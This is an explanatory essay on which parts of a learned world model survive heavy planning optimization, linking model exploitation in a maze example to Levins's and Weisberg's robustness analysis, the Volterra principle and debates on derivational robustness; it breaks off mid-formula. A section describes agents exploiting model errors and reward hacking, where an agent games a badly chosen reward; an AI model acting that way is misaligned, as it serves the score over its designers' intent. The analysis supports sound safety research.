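# Which Parts of a World Model Hold Up Under Heavy Optimization

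## What does it mean to optimize against a world model?

A world model is a model, usually learned from data, that predicts what follows when an agent in a given situation takes a given action. A robot or a game-playing program can use one to compare plans before acting in reality, where mistakes waste time and sometimes break things. Optimizing against a world model means choosing behaviour by the score the model gives it. Learned models are nearly always wrong somewhere, and a search for the best predicted outcome cannot by itself distinguish a good plan from one that scores well because of a wrong prediction. The harder the search, the more likely it is to return a plan whose score depends on an error.

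People also use the term more loosely. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who founded the startup World Labs, calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI, according to ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026). In the same report, the AI researcher Yann LeCun describes a world model as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions". The survey *World Models* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition, and the label now covers video generators that produce realistic footage without modeling actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, the term has a narrower meaning, a learned model of transitions together with a reward predictor. This is the relevant sense for planning, because a planner needs a model that takes actions as input.

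### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The *state* is the situation at one moment; for a robot in a maze, it can be just the cell the robot occupies. An *action* is one of the choices open to the agent, and a *transition* is the change of state that follows. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state. (Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, gives a more general version, in which the action depends on the task and on everything the agent has observed so far, because agents often cannot see the full state.)

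A *reward* is a number attached to a step, and the *return* is the total a policy collects, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Chance plays a part in most environments, so the usual aim, as Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it, is to maximize the expected value of this sum.

A *rollout* is a sequence of states and actions, either real or predicted by the world model. *Planning* means choosing actions by comparing predicted rollouts. In model predictive control, a common scheme, the agent carries out only the first action of the best plan, then plans again from the resulting state. An *ensemble* is a set of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points or on different samples of the data. Engineers often treat the spread of the models' predictions as a measure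 of uncertainty.

### A maze with one false gap

For example, an agent in a maze of 10 by 10 cells can try to step north, east, south or west from each cell, which makes 400 transitions. A step into a wall leaves it where it is. The agent starts in the top row, and the goal is three cells to the east in the same row. A wall separates the second cell from the third and also closes off the row below, so the shortest real route takes seven steps, going two rows down, three columns east and two rows up.

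A world model of this maze gets 399 transitions right. Its one error is predicting that the step east out of the second cell will succeed.

An engineer who checks every transition will find that the model is 99.75% accurate, and one who checks 50 at random will miss the error seven times in eight and conclude that the model is perfect. But a planner looking for the shortest path goes straight through the false gap, because in the model that route reaches the goal in three steps. In reality, the first step works and the next two run into the wall. Replanning does not help, because the model's best plan from the second cell is still to go east, so the agent keeps pushing at the wall indefinitely.

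Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, illustrate the problem with much the same picture, an agent that clips through a wall and arrives in 3 steps where the honest route takes 7. The 99.75% is generous by comparison with their own learned models of 10 by 10 mazes, which predicted 87.6% of transitions correctly, on average, before any repair. High accuracy has also failed to translate into good plans in a learned model that works from images. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, compared three trained models on a simple two-room navigation task, and with distant goals the two that were best at predicting one step ahead finished farther from the goal than random actions did. (That is three models with one training run each, so it is an existence proof more than a trend.)

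*Optimization pressure* is how hard a search selects for behaviour that the model scores highly. In the maze, we can increase it without changing the model by drawing more plans. The model predicts that only one of the 64 possible three-action plans, going east three times, reaches the goal. A search that draws one plan at random returns this false shortcut one time in 64. If it draws ten plans, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score, it returns the shortcut about 15% of the time. With 100 draws, this rises to 79%, and a search through all 64 plans always returns it.

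The same effect appears in more realistic settings. *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions* (2026) reports that the more candidate actions a planner scores, the more likely it is to choose one because the model overrates it, especially if that action is rare in the training data. Running more rollouts per action does not fix this, because averaging reduces random error but not systematic error. *CriticJEPA* (2026) found that extra optimization in a simulated maze improved the model's score much more than the outcome when the agent acted. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) discusses the comparison some researchers make between planning against a learned model and an adversarial attack on it. The planner ends up constructing an input on which the network fails, much as an attacker would on purpose.

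*Model exploitation* is the result: a policy scores well in the world model because of the model's errors, and does worse in reality. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer, Abel and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, turn this into a definition about rankings. Let J(π) be the return that a policy π can expect in reality, and Ĵ(π) the return that the model predicts for it. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

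J(π) > J(π′) but Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

Suppose the maze gives a reward of 1 on arrival and γ is 0.9. The model predicts a return of 0.81 for the shortcut and 0.53 for the detour. The prediction for the detour is correct, but the shortcut's actual return is 0.

### Why ask about parts

A world model contains many separate claims, and a *component* is any claim that someone could test on its own. The smallest component in the maze is a single transition rule, such as the rule that a step east from the first cell leads to the second. A component can also be a causal relation, such as the fact that carrying a key lets the agent open a door. It can be the prediction of one variable, such as the agent's position, even if the model predicts other variables very badly. A ranking of plans is also a component, and it can be right even when every number behind it is wrong. As *CriticJEPA* points out, an error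 that shifts the scores of all the candidates in a fixed set by the same amount doesn't change their order.

A component *survives* optimization if it stays true of the situations that the optimizer steers the agent into. This can differ greatly from accuracy on a random sample. Over the first three real steps in the maze, the model predicts one correctly. If the agent replans and keeps pushing, the model has still been right only once after twenty steps, so its accuracy on the steps this agent takes is 5% and falling. The step from the first cell to the second survives, as does the model's ranking of any two routes that avoid the gap, but the false transition does not. Survival also depends on the task. If the goal were directly below the start, with a clear way down, the same error would do no harm.

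Asking whether the whole model survives would rarely be informative. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that, in environments with finitely many states and actions where an agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, a model either ranks all policies exactly as reality does or reverses the order of some pair. The only exceptions are cases where every policy earns the same in reality or scores the same in the model. If a model is called exploitable when it reverses a pair, then almost every imperfect model is exploitable. The definition therefore doesn't separate a model with one false gap from one that is wrong about half the maze, which is a distinction engineers would want.

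Measuring the error in each part of a world model can distinguish models that have similar total error. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing the state matter to the task, including the agent's position and whether the door is open. The other six track distractions, such as a colour and a randomly moving object. The researchers then made models with deliberate errors and varied which numbers the errors affected. Two of these models had total prediction errors within 1% of each other, yet the same planner succeeded 97% of the time with one and 37% with the other. The better model had noise only in the distractions, while the worse one also had noise in the variables that the planner used.

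This is good evidence that the location of an error can matter more than its size. It is weaker as a guide to practice, because Wang and his co-authors designed the world and so knew in advance which variables mattered. When they tried to estimate relevance from a learned model instead, they reported a negative result. So it is still hard to tell which components to trust when the relevant variables aren't known in advance.

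### A wrong world model and a wrong reward

An agent can end up in the same place for a different reason. Suppose the model now has all 400 transitions right. The designer wants the agent at the goal, and rewards it for every step it spends within two cells of the goal, measured in a straight line through any walls. The second cell in the top row qualifies, so the agent steps east once and stays there by pushing at the wall, since the maze has no action for standing still.

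The two failures can look identical to an onlooker, but they differ in whether events matched the model's prediction. With the false gap, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, and the agent did not. When the reward is bad, everything happens as predicted, and the fault lies in what the designer chose to reward. Researchers call this second failure *reward hacking*.

The distinction matters for repair. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy consider a person who compares two imagined rollouts, one that clips through a wall in three steps and one that walks around it in seven. Asked which does better at the task, the person may well pick the clipping one, and training on that answer reinforces the error. Asked which is more physically realistic, the same person would be expected to pick the other. (Expected, because their experiments used an automatic judge with access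 to the true transitions, and no human annotators.)

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines reward hacking by the same reversal of rankings as model exploitation, but with two reward functions in place of two transition models. It shows that any case of model exploitation can be restated as reward hacking by constructing a suitable false reward. Some cases of reward hacking, however, can't be restated as model exploitation. If one policy always presses the left button, another always presses the right, and the reward depends only on the button pressed, then errors about where the presses lead can't change which policy looks better, but a reward attached to the wrong button can. The question of which parts of a world model hold up is about its predictions and takes the reward as given.

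### What false models agree on

Scientists have long used models they know to be false. *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (Levins, 1966) proposes a way to tell which results of such models to believe. A result may depend on a model's simplifications rather than its essentials. Everyone knows that places which touch on a map touch in reality and that the map's colours are arbitrary, but there is no such common knowledge about mathematical models. Levins therefore proposed treating the same problem with several models that share a biological assumption but make different simplifications. If they lead to similar results, the result is relatively independent of the details of any one model. Levins summarized the idea as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", and philosophers of science call the method *robustness analysis*.

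In the maze, one could build several world models in different ways and rely only on the transitions they agree on. If only one model contains the false gap, comparing the models exposes it. But if they all learned from the same recordings, and nobody in those recordings walked into that wall, they may all contain the gap and so agree on a *shared error*, a mistake that every model makes in the same direction.

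Robustness analysis may not show which parts of a world model will survive when an optimizer works against them. When Levins compared his models, nothing was searching for places where they were all wrong together. A planner that maximizes an ensemble's average score does search for such places, because exploiting a flaw that all the models share can be the easiest way to get a high score.

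## What makes a theorem robust?

Levins had practical reasons for using models he knew to be false. Biologists in the 1960s wanted to study genetics, age structure, competing species and changing environments together, because there was growing evidence that evolution can happen as fast as populations rise and fall. A faithful model of all this, Levins estimated, would need perhaps 100 simultaneous partial differential equations and hundreds of parameters, many of which would take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers of the time could not have solved the equations. And if someone had solved them, the answer would have been an expression so complicated that it meant nothing to a biologist. (Large learned world models come close to the brute-force approach that Levins rejected. Engineers now routinely fit millions of parameters to data, but the complaint that nobody can interpret the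 result still applies.)

Biologists therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they cannot maximize generality, realism and precision in one manageable model. Many fishery biologists gave up generality, modelling the short-term behaviour of one organism and getting numbers they could test. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism. They wrote general equations with exact solutions and hoped that the false assumptions would cancel out. Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They often assumed only that a curve rises or falls, so they could predict which of two environments would favour more specialized species, but not by how much.

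Even models this loose contain false assumptions, so Levins compared several at a time. The models share a *core assumption* but differ in their simplifications, called *auxiliary assumptions*. Levins called a result a *robust theorem* if the core assumption leads to it under many different auxiliary assumptions.

### A robust result and a fragile one

Levins's main example is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches, meaning they come to live in a wide range of conditions. He derived it from three models. The first has two kinds of habitat and a fitness curve of the same shape for every type of organism. The second has a continuous range of environments and fixes only the total area under the fitness curve. These models differ in many ways, but in both Levins calculated the best possible population without considering genes, and that shared simplification could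 explain why they agreed. He therefore added a third model, with one gene in two variants, in which the rules of inheritance limit the populations that can exist. It led to the same conclusion.

He also gave an example of agreement that he did not trust. In the logistic equation, a population x grows at the rate

rx(K − x)/K

where r is the rate of increase and K is the number of individuals that the environment can support. One can derive from this that a species with a higher r will have a smaller average population. The biologist Egbert Leigh found the same result in a model of many predator and prey species that has no K at all. But Levins noticed that the two derivations have a common explanation. In these equations, a high r speeds up the recovery of a small population and also the crash of an overlarge one. Nobody had intended r to do the second, and in nature it may not. The result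 is also easy to reverse. If other predators remove a constant fraction p of the population, it settles at K(1 − p/r), which is larger when r is higher.

So Levins wanted to know whether the agreement existed and what produced it. He did not think even a good answer would guarantee truth. *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality* calls "robustness" an unfortunate term because it suggests a solidity that Levins wasn't promising.

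### From agreement to a theorem

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea from mathematical models to measurement, perception and experiment. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, describes four procedures that all these uses have in common:

1. Use a variety of independent ways to derive, identify or measure something.
2. Look for what stays the same in all the results.
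3. Determine how far this sameness extends and what conditions it depends on.
4. Explain any cases where it fails.

The last two are easy to neglect, and one of Wimsatt's examples shows why they matter. To get clear pictures of Mars from weak television signals, scientists combined many images so that random noise averaged out. This also erased Deimos, one of the moons of Mars, because it was in a different place in each image. The scientists knew that Deimos existed, so they adjusted the program to bring it back. Someone who kept only what appeared in the same place in every image would have concluded that there was no moon.

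In *Robustness Analysis*, Weisberg (2005) divides the method into four steps for finding and stating a theorem. First, the modeller checks whether a diverse group of models all predict a common result. Second, the modeller looks for the structure that the models share and that produces the result in each of them. These two steps show only that one piece of mathematics leads to another, so the third step is to interpret both as descriptions of something in the world. The fourth is to change the models in various ways to find out what breaks the connection. The resulting theorem has the form "other things equal, if the common structure is present, the result will follow."

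The theorem is a conditional statement. Weisberg says that anyone who wants to use it to predict or explain a real case, such as a particular lake or forest, has to establish separately that the structure is present there and that nothing else interferes.

### The Volterra principle

Weisberg's main example began with a puzzle about fish. Fishing in the Adriatic declined during the First World War, and the fishery statistics showed predatory fish becoming more common relative to their prey. When fishing resumed after the war, the proportions shifted back. The mathematician Vito Volterra wanted to know why, and Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, describes the model that he used. Let x be the number of prey and y the number of predators, both in thousands. Then

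dx/dt = rx − axy

dy/dt = bxy − my

Without predators, the prey multiply at rate r. Predators catch them at a rate proportional to both populations, with constant a. The predators multiply by eating, with constant b, and die at rate m.

Suppose r = 1, a = 0.1, b = 0.02 and m = 0.5. The populations are in balance when both right-hand sides are zero. For the prey, this means r = ay, so there are r/a = 10 predators. For the predators, it means bx = m, so there are m/b = 25 prey. The number of predators therefore depends on how fast the prey multiply, and the number of prey depends on how fast the predators die.

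The populations in this model do not usually stay at the balance point. They cycle around it forever, but their averages over a cycle are still 25 and 10. To see this for the predators, divide the first equation by x, which gives

d(ln x)/dt = r − ay

Over a full cycle x returns to its starting value, so the left side adds up to zero. The average of r − ay must then also be zero, so the average of y is r/a. The same argument applied to the second equation gives an average of m/b for x.

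A poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers the growth rate of the prey from 1 to 0.8 and raises the death rate of the predators from 0.5 to 0.7. The new averages are 0.7/0.02 = 35 prey and 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators, so there are more prey than before even though the poison kills them. Fishing with nets that catch both kinds of fish has the same effect, which would explain why predators did relatively well when the fishing stopped. The *Volterra principle* is that removing a constant proportion of both species shifts the balance toward the prey.

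The model is very crude, however. For one thing, the prey would multiply without limit if there were no predators. Suppose instead that the environment can support at most 100 prey, so that their growth is rx(1 − x/100). The predator equation is the same as before, so there are still 25 prey at the balance point. The number of predators is now (1 − 0.25)/0.1 = 7.5. With the poison, the number of prey again rises to 35, and the number of predators falls to (1 − 0.35 − 0.2)/0.1 = 4.5. (Weisberg represents the poison as a reduction in r itself, which would give 5.2 predators instead of 4.5. The direction of the change is the same.)

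Weisberg also considers predators that get full. Suppose that a predator can catch at most 5 prey per unit of time, however many there are, so that its catch is 5(1 − e^(−0.02x)) instead of 0.1x. If each prey caught still adds 0.2 predators, we get the last row of this table:

| Model | Without poison | With poison | Predators per 100 prey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 25 prey, 10 predators | 35 prey, 8 predators | 40 → 23 |
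| Limit of 100 prey | 25 prey, 7.5 predators | 35 prey, 4.5 predators | 30 → 13 |
| Limit of 100 prey, and predators that get full | 34.7 prey, 9.1 predators | 60.2 prey, 3.4 predators | 26 → 6 |

The poison causes a change in the same direction in all three models, although the numbers differ a lot, so an ecologist could trust the simplest model for the direction. Other features of that model are artifacts. Its populations cycle forever, and the size of the swings depends only on the starting populations. With the limit on prey, the swings die away and the populations settle at the balance point.

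According to Weisberg, the models share a structure in which the number of predators depends mostly on the growth rate of the prey, and the number of prey depends mostly on the death rate of the predators. The robust theorem is that, other things equal, a general pesticide will increase the prey and reduce the predators in any system with this structure.

### Where the principle fails

Räz found a way to prove a version of the principle for many models at once. Suppose that each prey animal multiplies at a rate r·f(x), where f never increases as the prey become more numerous, and that each predator catches p(x) prey, where p always increases. All three models in the table are of this type. If we choose units so that each prey caught adds one predator, the balance point is where p(x) = m, and the ratio of predators to prey at that point is

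y/x = r·f(x)/m

The poison raises m, so the predators need more prey to break even, and x rises. As x rises, f(x) stays the same or falls. The poison also lowers r. The top of the fraction therefore shrinks and the bottom grows, so the ratio falls.

The proof is more general than a comparison of three models, but it is about the ratio and does not guarantee that the absolute number of predators falls. Räz also concludes that Weisberg's models were not really independent, since they all belong to one family and the principle holds in each of them for the same reason. Knowing that shared reason helps us understand the principle, but it also means that the models' agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be.

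The proof shows which assumptions the theorem depends on, and therefore where to look for failures. The theorem can fail if f increases, so that each prey animal multiplies faster when there are more of them, which Räz considers realistic for small populations. If f increases by a larger percentage than the catch does, a weak poison can raise the ratio of predators to prey. The theorem can also fail if predators catch less when prey are plentiful, which can happen if the prey are toxic or interfere with the hunt. The balance point then moves toward fewer prey instead of more.

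It is less clear how often such failures would occur in nature, because populations don't stay near an unstable balance point. Räz says that a rising f can break the principle even at a stable balance point, but the stability condition in the same paper requires the catch to rise by a larger percentage than f does, which is enough to make the ratio fall. So it seems that a small dose can't cause this failure at a stable balance point, though a dose large enough to move the populations to a different part of the curve might. Stability also matters for predators that get full. With some parameter values their populations cycle forever, and Räz points out that nobody has shown that the average over such a cycle equals the balance point.

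The size of the dose also matters for a simpler reason. In the model with a limit of 100 prey, a stronger poison means more prey only until the killing rate reaches 0.5, when there are 50 prey and no predators. Any further poison only kills prey, and at a rate of 0.9 only 10 are left. The model without the limit predicts 70 prey at the same rate. Someone who used that model to find the dose that gives the most prey would choose a rate close to 1 and wipe out nearly all of them. Both models predict that a weak poison increases the number of prey, but a search for the best dose leads to the region where their predictions differ.

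### Different kinds of robustness

The models in the table differ in structure, but models can vary in other ways too. Weisberg and Reisman (2008), in *The Robust Volterra Principle*, distinguish three kinds of robustness and argue that the principle has all of them. *Parameter robustness* means a result persists when the numbers in a model change. In the simplest model, the poison has the same effect for any positive values of r, a, b and m, as long as it doesn't kill prey faster than they multiply. *Structural robustness* means the result persists when the causes in the model change, such as when we add a limit on prey. *Representational robustness* means it persists in a different mathematical framework.

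To test the last of these, Weisberg and Reisman used two individual-based models, simulations that follow each animal separately. Animals live and die in discrete steps, partly by chance, and there is no equation for the population as a whole. The simulated populations still followed the Volterra principle. This is a more demanding test than adding a term to an equation, because the simulations drop some simplifications that all the equations share. In the equations, for instance, a population can shrink to a tenth of a wolf and then recover. According to the notes for a wolf-and-sheep simulation in NetLogo, a programming environment for such models, equations of this kind underestimate extinctions in small populations. But a simulation shows only what happened in the runs carried out, whereas Räz's proof covers every case that meets its assumptions.

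Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen (2023), in *Robustness analysis*, suggest that agreement between different frameworks may be more valuable than the other kinds, but say that examples are hard to find. They think comparing frameworks may be most useful when the results disagree. One of their cases concerns how communication among scientists affects what a community learns. Several models had given similar results, but a group of researchers could not reproduce them in a model in which scientists exchange arguments. This led the group to the assumptions responsible for the difference and helped show which kinds of research the earlier results apply to.

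Kinds of robustness also differ in what agrees. Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warns that reasons for trusting one kind may not carry over to another. *Derivational robustness* means that a result follows from different sets of assumptions, as the Volterra principle does. *Inferential robustness* means that different ways of analysing data lead to the same conclusion. For example, an economist might estimate the effect of a tax from one set of records, using several statistical models, and get a similar number each time. *Measurement robustness* means that different measuring procedures agree, as when two thermometers that work on different physical principles show the same temperature.

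These kinds of robustness are easy to confuse in learned world models. If five networks trained on the same recordings make the same prediction, this is closer to the economist's five analyses of one set of records than to the agreement between models in the table. It suggests that the prediction doesn't depend on the details of the training, but it can't rule out an error that comes from the recordings. If a camera and a touch sensor both detect a wall, that is measurement robustness, which is a better reason to believe the wall is there.

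### Criteria for a learned world model

A component of a world model can be stated in the same form as Weisberg's theorems. In the maze, one such component is that, other things equal, if a wall separates two cells, an agent that tries to step from one to the other will stay where it is. Together, the work of Levins, Wimsatt and Weisberg suggests six criteria for calling such a claim robust.

- *Someone has identified the core.* Biologists can usually read their assumptions off the equations, but the assumptions of a neural network are hidden in its weights. It isn't enough that several networks all predict that the step will fail. An engineer would need evidence that they predict it because of the wall, for example by removing the wall from the input and checking that the prediction changes.
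- *The auxiliary assumptions vary.* Networks that differ only in their random starting points share nearly all their simplifications. A better comparison would also vary the architecture, the form of the input and the length of a time step, and would ideally include a different kind of model, such as a simulator that someone wrote by hand.
- *The models are independent in the ways that matter.* Networks trained on the same recordings can agree because of a shared error, like the false gap in the maze. Philosophers call this kind of agreement *pseudo-robustness*.
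- *The claim has a stated scope.* For a world model, this means saying which states and actions the claim covers, and for how many steps of a rollout. An optimizer can easily steer the agent outside that range, much as the search for the best dose of poison left the range in which the models agreed.
- *The failures have an explanation.* Suppose that four networks predict a wall and one predicts a gap. Outvoting the fifth network would hide the problem. If it turns out that the training data contained very few visits to that cell, then the predictions for other rarely visited cells are suspect too, including those on which all five networks agree.
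- *There is evidence that the core holds in reality.* The Volterra principle is no use to a fishery in which the number of predators depends on something other than the growth of their prey. In the maze, the wall has to exist and be solid. The agent can check this by walking into it once, but in a larger environment engineers can test only a sample of such claims, and the policy they later optimize may depend on one that they did not test.

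## Can agreement among false models be evidence?

A modeller who derives the same result from five sets of equations describing fish has learned something about the equations, but it is less obvious that the result is true of the fish. Orzack and Sober (1993) pressed this objection against Levins in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*. They concluded that the idea of robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft, 2010, *Going Outside the Model*) and that its bearing on truth is highly problematic.

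They took the word "theorem" literally, so they counted a result R as robust if it follows logically from every model in a set. Weisberg describes the three situations they thought a modeller could then face.

In the first case, the modeller knows that at least one of the models is true. Then R is also true, because whatever follows from a true model is true. The modeller doesn't need to know which model is the true one.

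In the second case, the modeller knows that all the models are false. Their agreement on a result doesn't guarantee that it is true, because false models have both true and false consequences. For instance, all three predator–prey models falsely imply that a population can recover from a tenth of an animal.

In the third case, the modeller doesn't know whether any of the models is true. If there is a 30% chance that one of them is true, R must be at least 30% likely, but the agreement is no reason to assign R a higher probability.

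Levins was in the second situation, as modellers usually are, so the method seems to work only for people who don't need it.

This argument treats each model as a single statement that is either true or false, so it is weaker against claims about components. A network that is wrong about one corner of a maze can be right about every transition in another corner. Suppose an engineer has grounds for thinking that at least one of five networks is right about the whole top row. Any prediction about that row on which all five agree is then true, even though all five are false as models of the maze. But the engineer needs to have those grounds already, because the agreement doesn't provide them.

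### Where observation comes in

Orzack and Sober also accused Levins of proposing a non-empirical form of confirmation, in which a statement gains support without anyone looking at the world. They had some reason to read him this way, because he had written that one fragile result "cannot be asserted as a biological fact", which suggests that a robust one can.

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, denied that comparing models was a rival to observation. Biologists use observation to choose the core assumption and decide which auxiliary assumptions are plausible, and again to test the predictions. Between these steps, they compare models to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing". If a result does not depend on the exact shape of a fitness curve, they don't have to spend years measuring the curve. *A strategy to what end?*, a more recent study of Levins's research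 programme, supports this modest reading.

Weisberg agrees with the critics that robustness analysis does not itself confirm anything. He thinks robust theorems get their support from *low-level confirmation*, his term for evidence that a mathematical framework can represent a certain kind of thing. Suppose a biologist has watched a population for 20 generations and found that it follows the logistic equation. Predicting that the population will keep following the equation is risky. The claim that the equation will keep predicting the population's size if it does is much safer, because such equations have a long record of success. Similarly, Weisberg argues that once a modeller has shown mathematically that a structure produces a result, low-level confirmation allows the modeller to read this as a claim about causes in nature.

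Low-level confirmation applies to the whole framework, so it cannot by itself show which of the framework's results to trust. The endless cycles in Volterra's simplest model come from the same calculus as his principle about poison, so they have the same confirmation, but ecologists treat the cycles as an artifact. Similarly, neural networks have a good record of representing physical environments, but a network can represent a maze with a false gap just as easily as the real maze.

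Weisberg could partly answer this. Even if any system that obeyed Volterra's equations exactly would cycle forever, no real system obeys them exactly. A robust theorem requires only that a certain structure be present, so more real systems are likely to meet its condition. This makes robust theorems more useful than fragile ones, but not better confirmed.

Weisberg would prefer to check by observation whether a particular lake has the structure. But where data are scarce, he suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models of a phenomenon all contain the structure, the phenomenon very likely has it too. This is the weakest step in his account. Ecologists might put the same structure into all their models because it keeps the mathematics manageable, or because they learned it from the same textbook.

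In *The Elusive Basis of Inferential Robustness*, the philosopher James Justus (2012) examines several accounts of robustness, with particular attention to models of ecosystems and the global climate. He finds that an appropriate basis for inferring confidence in a result from agreement among models "has proven elusive". He also criticizes the claim that such agreement confirms a result in the way that varied evidence does.

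### Can a derivation change what we should believe?

In 2025, Orzack and Sober returned to the subject with Brian McLoone, in *The Epistemic Status of Derivational Robustness*. Their argument, as Lehtinen reports it, uses the standard theory of probability, in which every logical truth has a probability of 1. It is a logical truth that a given set of equations implies a given result. Call this truth T, and let H be any hypothesis about the world. Then

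p(H | T) = p(H and T) / p(T) = p(H) / 1 = p(H)

so learning T leaves the probability of H where it was. If robustness analysis consists of learning such truths, it can't support anything.

The argument is valid, but it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical truth, which no real person does. Someone who has never tried to factor 8,051 might reasonably think it could be prime. Learning that it is 83 × 97 changes that person's mind, even though the equation is a logical truth. Volterra was in a similar position before he worked out what his equations implied about poison.

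In *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Lehtinen (2026) builds his reply on this. He proposes two rules for modellers who find out only gradually what follows from what. The rules concern p(R|X), where R is a result and X is a component of a model. Normally, p(R|X) means the probability that R is true given that X is true, but that is undefined when X is an assumption with no chance of being true. Lehtinen therefore uses it to mean, roughly, how likely X is to be needed to derive R.

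- *The Derivational Confirmation Rule.* If a modeller derives R from a set of identified components that includes X, and nobody has derived R from exactly that set before, then p(R|X) should go up.
- *The Derivational Disconfirmation Rule.* If a modeller derives R from a set of identified components that does not include X, then p(R|X) should go down, or the probability that X is needed should drop to zero.

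Lehtinen applies them to the Volterra principle. The first derivation uses a core assumption, C, that more predators slow the growth of the prey while more prey speed up the growth of the predators. It also uses three auxiliary assumptions: prey cannot take cover (A₁), the growth of the predator population doesn't depend on how crowded the predators are (A₂), and the poison affects both species proportionally (A₃). Before the derivation, there was little reason to connect any of these assumptions with the result, so the first rule raises all four.

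A modeller then lets the prey take cover and finds that the result still follows. Lehtinen gives no numbers for this step, so we will invent some. Suppose the modeller thinks exactly one of the four components is responsible for the result, and divides the probability among them as in the middle column.

| Component | Before the second derivation | After it |
|---|---|---|
| C, the link between the species | 40% | 57% |
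| A₁, prey cannot take cover | 30% | 0% |
| A₂, crowding doesn't affect predators | 20% | 29% |
| A₃, the poison is proportional | 10% | 14% |

The second derivation rules out A₁, so its 30% probability is divided among the other three in proportion to their earlier probabilities. C becomes more probable because one alternative has been eliminated. A₂ and A₃ also become more probable, but only because nobody has yet tried a derivation without them. Lehtinen accepts this, and notes that later work found the principle somewhat robust to changes in A₂ as well.

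The gain also depends on how seriously the modeller had suspected the discarded assumption. If the modeller had given A₁ only a 1% chance of being responsible, ruling it out would have raised C from 40% to 40.4%. Lehtinen's first rule applies only if at least one of the discarded assumptions might have mattered. Engineers can easily make a robustness test look stronger than it is by varying things they never expected to make a difference.

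The first rule seems to reward irrelevant additions. If R follows from C, A₁, A₂ and A₃, it also follows from those four plus the assumption that the moon is made of green cheese, since an extra premise never invalidates a proof. Nobody has used that set of five before, so the rule would raise the probability that R depends on the assumption about the moon. Lehtinen blocks this with the second rule. The modeller has already derived R without that assumption, so the probability that R depends on it is zero. The underlying principle, which Lehtinen takes from the philosopher Gerhard Schurz, is that support for a combination of assumptions spreads to one of them only if that assumption is needed to make the evidence likely.

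This works well for equations, where a modeller can list the assumptions and remove one. The rules only help with a neural network once an engineer knows which inputs a prediction depends on.

### How evidence for one result can support another

Lehtinen's rules answer the argument about logical truths, but he acknowledges that they provide only knowledge of the models, a gain he calls non-empirical. If E is a direct observation that supports R, a second derivation does not change how strongly E supports R.

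Even a finding that a model doesn't need some factor applies only to the models. The economist Thomas Schelling showed, with counters on a checkerboard, that mild preferences for neighbours of one's own race can be enough to produce segregation. His model included no racist city planning. It doesn't follow that racist planning played no part in segregating real cities, because both causes may have been at work, each sufficient by itself. The second rule sets a component to zero only if that component belongs to the models being compared, and merely lowers the probability of causes that the modellers left out.

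Lehtinen connects the models to the world through *indirect confirmation*, in which evidence for one result supports another because both depend on the same components. His example is climate models, which reproduce past warming and predict future warming. Scientists can check only the first result so far. The core is the extra carbon dioxide, and the auxiliary assumptions include different treatments of clouds and ice, many of them known to be false. If both results depend on the core, the match with past temperatures is some evidence for the forecast.

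Lehtinen argues that both results have to be robust for this to work. Suppose two models with different cloud assumptions both reproduce past temperatures, but only the second has been run into the future. Its forecast might come from its false treatment of clouds, which the success with past temperatures does not support. If the first model is then run forward and gives the same forecast, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

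Climate scientists also remove the extra carbon dioxide from their models to test whether the simulated warming depends on it. Without it, the models typically fail to reproduce the observed warming of about 1 °C. If they had succeeded, past temperatures would not be evidence for a forecast based on carbon dioxide. Getting the same result from another model can therefore reduce support for a forecast as well as add to it.

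The same reasoning could apply to a learned world model. Suppose a network has correctly predicted in hundreds of tests that walls stop the agent, and now makes the same prediction about a wall the agent has never touched. The tests are evidence for the new prediction if the network uses one general rule about walls for both, but not if it has memorized the tested cells and bases the new prediction on something else, such as the colour of the floor. The success rate in the tests can be the same either way, so the engineer needs to know what each prediction depends on.

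Two climate models nearly always share some false assumption, and McLoone, in a separate paper, objects that evidence can't confirm a combination that includes one. Such a combination has a probability of zero, and updating by Bayes' rule leaves it at zero. Lehtinen replies that by this standard no idealized model could gain support, which would condemn most of science. He thinks modellers can often judge that the shared falsehood is probably unnecessary before anyone has derived the result without it. This is sensible, but much of the support then depends on the modellers' judgment instead of the derivations. Lehtinen also describes his account of how evidence confirms models as a preliminary outline.

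He also says that robustness can raise confidence in a result without making it high, and that because the support is indirect it "may never be very strong". According to *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, high confidence requires showing that the result is independent of every false assumption in the models. This is rarely possible, even for models with only a few equations.

### Models as measuring instruments

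One can also treat a model as an instrument, which avoids the question of what follows from what. *The Unity of Robustness* (Dethier 2024) starts from the claim that an object will be travelling at about 10 metres per second after falling for one second. We could check this by dropping something and measuring its speed with a radar gun, or by consulting a model of falling bodies. If we have good reason to trust the radar gun, its reading makes the claim more probable, and Dethier says the same is true of the model's result.

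He then applies a theorem about any two pieces of evidence. Let A and B be two reports in favour of a hypothesis H. The strength of a report is the probability of getting it if H is true, divided by the probability of getting it if H is false. The strength of the two together is

strength of A × strength of B × S(A, B | H) / S(A, B | not-H)

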